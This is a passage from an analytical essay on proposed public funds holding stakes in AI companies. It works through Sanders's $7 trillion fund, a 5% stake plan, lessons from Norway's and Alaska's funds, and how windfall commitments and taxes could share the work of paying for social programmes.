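Sanders wants the government to use its power as an owner. The seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The Senate bill would require the directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurts other shareholders. The commissioners couldn't own shares in the companies and would have to publish their votes. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the government's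 payments to citizens would still depend on the companies making money.

Non-voting shares, which O'Keefe and colleagues preferred for the clause, would make it harder for a president to interfere in the company, but the government would still have an interest in the company's success. Ordinary safety laws are a better way to control AI companies because they also cover companies the government has no stake in.

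### What if AI shares fall?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses rather than the government. This is misleading because the government would own half of each company and so bear half of the loss. It wouldn't owe anyone money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but if share prices halved, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion.

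The public would notice because the fund is supposed to spend 5% of its value each year. At $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American if the government pays it all out in cash. At $3.5 trillion, each person would get about $500.

Even the first year's cash could be hard to find. Cameron points out that technology companies usually pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and that 5% is about ten times the typical payout. If the companies paid 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person. The rest would have to come from selling shares, so Cameron argues that the government can't both spend the gains and keep its votes.

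Selling shares would reduce the fund's influence as a shareholder, though the effect would take years to matter much. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, which would still make it a very powerful shareholder. If the share price rose by 10% a year, the fund would be worth more at the end than at the start.

A fund that owned only AI companies would protect people if AI succeeded, but do little for them if AI failed and dragged down the economy. If investors have been too optimistic, AI shares could crash in a recession, when the government is also collecting less tax.

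### How long would the money last?

In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke argue that both plans are far too small. They value 5% stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. If the government sold all these shares evenly over ten years while the price rose by 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion. Social Security alone, the main American pension programme, needs another $2.6 trillion by 2032 to avoid a 22% cut in benefits.

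They are right about the 5% plan but too dismissive of Sanders's. At $350 billion a year, his fund could provide $2.1 trillion in six years even if it never grew, as long as it could raise the cash. That would cover most of the Social Security gap but leave nothing for people who lost their jobs to AI.

Both funds look small compared with wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. Sanders's $350 billion could replace about 3% of that. If the 5% fund also paid out a twentieth of its value each year, it would provide $40 billion, or about 0.3% of wages.

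Hill and Menke would instead have the government borrow $24 trillion over ten years and invest it in funds that track the whole American stock market. They expect the investments to grow to $45 trillion, leaving the government $21 trillion after repaying the $24 trillion, but they don't subtract the interest on the debt. At the rates they give, steady monthly investments would grow to about $40 trillion, while the debt with interest would reach about $30 trillion. The government would keep about $10 trillion if shares did as well as they have in the past, and taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall if they didn't.

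### What kept the Alaskan and Norwegian funds going?

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990, and it now holds about $2.2 trillion. The fund invests oil money in small stakes in thousands of companies abroad, and owns no more than 10% of any of them. If oil prices collapse, it still has its shares in banks, drug makers and shops. An AI fund that kept all its AI shares would instead leave public money dependent on the AI industry.

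To keep politicians from draining the fund, Norway also has a guideline that governments spend only its expected return, currently about 3% a year. The same guideline would let the US government spend about $210 billion a year from Sanders's $7 trillion, or roughly $600 per American. That is well below the $1,000 he promises, but the fund would be much more likely to survive a long fall in share prices.

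Alaska relies more on its voters to protect its fund. Its constitution bars politicians from spending the principal, and residents have received a dividend every year since 1982, so most families would notice if somebody dismantled the fund. But the size of the dividend is much less secure, and someone who had lost her job couldn't plan her rent around it. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the Senate bill.

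An American fund could copy much of this. It could accept shares in AI companies, sell them gradually on a published schedule and buy shares in companies around the world. This would make the public less dependent on AI companies and give the government less reason to protect them. But the fund would miss some of the gains if AI companies did far better than other companies, which is the possibility a windfall clause is meant to cover. Keeping perhaps a quarter of the money in AI shares might be a reasonable compromise.

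A country can also easily keep the benefits of these funds for itself. Norwegians have no duty to share their fund with Malawi, and both American plans would pay only people in the United States. The public fund that *The Windfall Clause* considers as an alternative could instead give dividends and votes to everyone in the world.

If the 5% fund paid out $40 billion a year, each person in the world would get about $5. If only Americans were paid, each would get nearly $120. Few American voters would give up the $115 difference for a worldwide fund, but such a fund would give Malawi about $110 million a year, far more than it could raise by taxing AI sales.

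### Dividing the work

One way to combine taxes and commitments is to use them for different purposes. Taxes would pay for what people at home have a legal right to, such as unemployment insurance and health care. Commitments would mostly pay for work abroad, where very little national tax revenue goes.

In the example with the $2.4 trillion company, the US government would keep its full $504 billion and the distributor would spend $250.8 billion in poorer countries. That is about half of what the Center for Global Development estimates it would cost to lift everyone out of extreme poverty with cash. Crowding out would also be less of a problem.

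This division would also make the replacement rule much easier to write. A global tax could replace the clause to the extent that the money went to the same countries, but an American tax spent on Americans never would, however well Congress designed it. The independent body would still have to check where the money went, but it wouldn't have to decide whether a whole tax system was good enough.

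Poorer countries also need reliable taxes to fund their own entitlements. The division therefore works best if every country can tax the business done there, and commitments favour places like Malawi that have too few paying customers to raise much from such a tax.

Donors haven't agreed to any of this, and none of the largest AI commitments requires spending abroad. Politicians may also object when an American company sends billions of dollars overseas while Americans are losing their jobs, especially if the company deducts the gift from its taxes. Companies could weaken that objection by giving up the deduction, which would cost the company in the example $52.7 billion.

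Commitments could also help at home in the years before a tax passes. Hill and Menke see the 5% plan as temporary support while a bigger fund grows. A donor can fund a wage insurance trial next year without waiting for Congress.

The sums would be too small to do much more than that. If Anthropic's company-owned fund spent 5% of its $70 billion each year, it could pay $25,000 to about 140,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand American workers. Even payments on this scale could make a tax seem less urgent, as voluntary action did in the experiments on pollution rules. To avoid this, a donor could set an end date at the start, publish how many people the money would reach, and move the money abroad once a tax took over. If Congress hadn't acted by the end date, the donor would have to choose between cutting off people who had come to rely on the payments and continuing to do the government's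 job.
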